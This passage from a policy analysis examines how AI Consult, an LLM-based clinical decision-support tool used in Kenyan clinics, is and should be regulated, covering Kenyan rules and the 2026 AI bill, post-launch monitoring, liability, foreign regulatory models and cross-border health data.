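The trial paper gives no reason for the Board's decision, which is a little surprising. Kenya Law's online text of the *Pharmacy and Poisons Act* (1956, as amended) defines a medical device to include software that the manufacturer intends for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment of disease, and AI Consult comments on diagnoses and treatments. The Board may have reasoned that the tool only advises the clinician, who makes the diagnosis. The Act also defines a clinical trial as a study of pharmaceutical products, so it is unclear how the Board should handle a trial of software.

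Whatever the reason, the decision was not an approval, so a company that launched AI Consult across Kenya could not claim that the regulator had found it safe. The Board can withdraw marketing authorisations, recall medical products and monitor them after launch. But while the tool stays outside its scope, there is no authorisation to withdraw, and a clinic presumably has no duty to report a harmful error to the Board. Health ministries abroad would also have no Kenyan review to build on.

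The *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), from Mateen's employer PATH, warns that generative AI has advanced faster than the rules for using it responsibly. It lists limited local capacity for oversight among the risks in poorer countries.

### Kenyan rules in 2026

The Board has since written rules that seem to cover AI Consult, though press reports disagree about whether they are in force. In April 2026 The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that the Board had just published a guideline requiring makers of medical software to prove that it is safe and accurate before selling it. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called the guidance a draft, and in May *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Board was still drafting the rules. Ngugi lists among the products covered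 AI systems that help clinicians make medical decisions, as AI Consult does.

The Board does not appear to have said publicly whether it has looked at the tool again. Anyone planning a wider launch should ask the Board for a written decision on the version they intend to use.

If the guideline applies, Penda could probably meet most of it. According to Ouma, developers would have to document the software's design and risks, provide clinical evidence, track versions, monitor performance after launch and report to the Board every year. The trial and the 2025 study would supply much of the clinical evidence.

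Other requirements are a poor fit for a tool built on another company's model. The Board wants developers to train AI on Kenyan data, but Penda did not train GPT-4o and can change only the prompt. Software that keeps learning after launch must be able to return to an earlier version. That rule may not apply, because GPT-4o does not learn from Penda's notes, but Penda could not go back to GPT-4o after OpenAI shuts it down.

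Parliament has not filled this regulatory gap. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) describes a bill published in February that would regulate AI and create an AI commissioner. Capital FM's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) reports that the bill sorted AI systems into four risk levels and put most of the new duties on high-risk systems in sectors such as health care. The bill would have allowed the commissioner to register and audit AI systems and investigate complaints about them.

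In October a Senate committee rejected Kenya's AI bill as too harsh for a young industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The bill included fines of up to 5 million shillings (about $38,000) or a percentage of turnover, and prison terms for some offences. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee wants legislation to wait for a national policy. Kenya therefore still has no dedicated AI law.

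### Safeguards that ended with the trial

Patients in the trial had protections that a clinic does not normally provide:

| Safeguard | In the trial | In routine use, unless someone adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval | A Kenyan ethics committee approved the study; two counties and the national science commission authorised it | Nobody outside the clinic reviews the plan |
| Safety board | Five independent members reviewed the data and could recommend stopping | No equivalent |
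| Follow-up | Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 | Patients must come back or complain |
| Physician review | Six physicians judged events without knowing who had the tool | The clinic's own quality team audits some notes |
| Serious events | Researchers reported them within 48 hours, with details within five working days | Staff file incident reports if they notice a problem |

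The phone calls would be the most serious loss, because they turned up far more serious events per visit than Penda's staff reports did. Phoning everyone would be too expensive, but a clinic network could call a random 500 patients a month. At the trial's rates, it would find about 10 treatment failures a month but fewer than two hospital admissions or deaths. Over several months, the network could notice a large rise in treatment failures, but it would still depend on staff reports and hospital records to track admissions and deaths.

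The trial team also monitored the software's setup, and they report promptly finding and correcting the configuration error that let officers in the control group use AI Consult in 45 visits.

The error probably did little harm, but switching the alerts off by mistake could. If a software update did this at one clinic, officers might take the lack of pop-ups as a sign that their notes were fine. In the trial, the researchers had a list of who should have the tool and could compare it with the system's records. A routine deployment needs a similar list, showing which clinics have the tool and which prompt, model and settings each one uses. The trial paper refers to a "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o without explaining it, which suggests that even careful researchers can lose track of such details.

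An automatic alarm could catch a silent failure. Suppose a third of visits normally produce a red alert, as at the end of the 2025 study, and that visits are independent. The chance that 30 visits in a row produce none is

(2/3)³⁰ ≈ 0.000005

Across all of Penda's clinics, a run of this length would occur by chance about once every 18 months. A clinic with 2,000 visits a month sees 30 patients in about 11 hours, so the alarm would usually go off within half a day of a failure. It would not catch subtler faults, such as an old version of the prompt. To detect those, the software could send a few invented notes to the model every morning and check that it returns the expected colours.

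### Who should do what after launch

Okumu, the Kenyan surgeon who was sceptical of the proposal, told Michigan Public that "oversight has to stay active" because even approved AI can cause harm. This seems right for any medical product, and especially for AI Consult. An approval covers only the version the regulator examined, but Penda can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon and OpenAI decides how long the model remains available. Okumu's principle has little effect until specific people are assigned duties.

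The clinic operator should keep the logs, since its record system already holds the notes. Each entry should include the text sent to the model, the reply, the colour shown, the versions of the prompt and model, and what the clinician changed afterwards. A count of rejected alerts would be hard to interpret without the clinicians' reasons. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is seldom wrong, so many rejections are probably harmless.

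Physicians who do not work for the operator should review a random sample of the advice. The clinicians using the tool cannot do this alone, because they acted at least partly on more than half of the unsafe advice that the trial's panel found. If the reviewers read 200 red alerts a month, they would expect to find about eight unsafe ones at the trial's rate of 4.2%. At that rate, a rule to investigate whenever they found 15 or more would be triggered by chance about one month in 45. If the true rate doubled, the rule would be triggered in about seven months out of ten, so a doubling would rarely go unnoticed for more than two or three months.

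At the $9.17 per assessment paid in the Rwandan study, the monthly review would cost about $1,800. That is 5.5 cents a visit for a network of Penda's size, which is more than the model itself costs, and about half a cent a visit for a network ten times larger. The reviewers should also read some notes that received a green signal, because problems the tool missed won't appear in a sample of alerts.

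Some events should lead to suspension before the next monthly review. The clearest is a death or hospital admission that the reviewers attribute to the tool's advice. Others are alerts that fail to appear, or repeated dangerous suggestions about one drug. The operator could then switch off the tool, or only the affected type of advice, while it investigates. A health ministry official should have the authority to order this the same day without the supplier's agreement. Clinics would go back to the care they gave before they had the tool, so a mistaken suspension of a few days should do limited harm.

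A change of model needs approval from someone other than the company selling it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A ministry could likewise approve the plan for retesting a new model before anyone knows the results. Small changes to the prompt could go through a shorter test.

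Liability is the hardest duty to assign. In the trial, the treating clinician kept full responsibility for the patient, and suppliers would presumably like that to continue. Holding the clinician responsible is reasonable when she could judge the decision for herself. It is less fair when an alert failed to appear, or when she follows a bad alert while her employer ranks her by how few red alerts she leaves unresolved.

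The tool's logs could add to the pressure on clinical officers to accept its advice. If a patient dies after an officer rejected a correct red alert, the logs will show the warning and the rejection. An officer who fears being sued may start accepting doubtful advice because that is easier to defend. A contract could reduce this pressure by making the operator responsible for the prompt, settings and training, and the software supplier responsible for faults in its system. The officer would be responsible only for doing what a competent colleague would have done with the same information. The contract could also settle who pays if a patient sues, though it could not remove the patient's right to do so.

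### Rules from elsewhere

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on the use in health of large multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of input, such as GPT-4o. The guidance recommends that governments introduce independent audits after release when such a model is used on a large scale, with published results broken down by type of user. This recommendation suits the proposal for worldwide use, but it is only advice, so a country would have to write it into law or into its contracts to make it binding.

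American law is more permissive. Since 2016 it has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026 and no longer insists that the software list several options when only one is clinically appropriate.

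AI Consult might qualify, since it gives a reason with every colour rating. But an LLM generates its stated reason too, and that reason may not be what produced the advice. The FDA has also been stricter about urgent alerts, which leave too little time for checking, and an alert to give an infant oxygen is urgent.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, generally requires software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment to have a certificate from an independent body before it is sold. The requirements are stricter when a wrong decision could do more harm. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, but these will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

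In a January 2026 presentation, Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board (2026) lists the outside authorities whose decisions it already relies on, including the FDA, the EU's certifying bodies and the WHO. Muchangi (2025) reports that under a five-year health agreement with the United States, Kenya should accept FDA authorisation for some products by December 2026. If AI Consult is exempt in the United States, however, Kenya would have no FDA decision to rely on, because the FDA does not authorise exempt software. An EU certificate would be more useful, but nobody appears to have sought one.

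Other African countries, such as South Africa and Rwanda, could require approval for AI Consult even if Kenya does not. SAHPRA (2025), South Africa's medicines regulator, lists treatment recommendation systems for health professionals as an example of an AI-enabled medical device. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) sets out an approval process based partly on European, Saudi and Egyptian guidance. For a worldwide launch, it would be sensible to prepare one file of evidence that meets the strictest country's standard and use it everywhere.

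### Patients' notes sent abroad

Agweyu and colleagues report that the trial complied with Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. The software removed direct identifiers from the notes, and patients consented after learning that an AI tool might assist their clinician. The paper's account of the consent process does not mention that the notes would go to a company abroad.

The Act classes health data as sensitive and allows people to process it outside Kenya only with the patient's consent and confirmed safeguards. The Act covers only information about an identifiable person, so the central legal question is whether a note without a name still counts. Many would not, but a note about a four-month-old with a rare heart defect might identify the child to someone who knew the clinic and the date. Notes from roughly 200 Penda visits a year would also include a possible identifier in the free text,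 at the rate Penda's data team found.

If the notes count as personal data, telling patients about the tool and letting them opt out may not be enough. The clinic would need recorded consent and software that can be switched off for a single visit. About 3% of eligible patients declined to join the trial. If the same share refused in routine use, a network with Penda's 400,000 visits a year would have to switch the tool off about 12,000 times a year.

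The Board's guideline could be a bigger obstacle than the Act. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the Board's work on medical devices, told The Star that developers must show that they will keep data in Kenya and not share it with third parties. Read literally, these requirements would rule out AI Consult's current design, which sends notes to OpenAI at every visit. The Board might exempt notes without identifiers. If it does not, Penda would need to run a model on Kenyan servers, which is another reason to test an open-weight model.

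### Clinicians who already use chatbots

The most persuasive objection to these duties is that clinicians will use other AI tools in the meantime. PATH's learning agenda reports that over half of clinicians in high-resource settings already use AI tools, but that much less is known about use in poorer countries. A Kenyan clinical officer with a difficult case and a phone can ask a public chatbot. Nobody removes the patient's name first, adds Kenyan guidelines to the question, or keeps a log that a physician could review. If strict rules keep AI Consult out of a clinic, clinicians there may still use AI for some patients, but with worse advice.

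Officers in the control group may have used AI chatbots during the trial. They had their usual access to "routine information resources", and the paper does not mention whether these included chatbots. If they did, the trial partly compared AI Consult with unsupervised AI.

Kenyan law could make the problem worse because it defines a medical device by its manufacturer's intended use. A purpose-built clinical tool may therefore need approval, while a general chatbot that gives the same advice does not.

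Delaying the tool harms patients only if it improves their outcomes. If the trial's central estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients is right, a six-month delay in a network with 400,000 visits a year would mean about 1,000 avoidable failures, most of them mild. The objection is therefore strongest against requirements that take years and yield little information, such as retraining a model that already follows Kenyan guidelines.

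That argument is much weaker against monitoring. Logs, a list of settings, a monthly review and a person who can switch the tool off would take weeks to arrange, and monitoring can run while clinicians use the tool. The Board could give provisional permission on those terms and allow a year or two for stronger clinical evidence. The shelved AI bill included a similar scheme for start-ups to try out products under supervision. A health ministry can write the same conditions into its contract with the supplier without waiting for Parliament to revive the bill.
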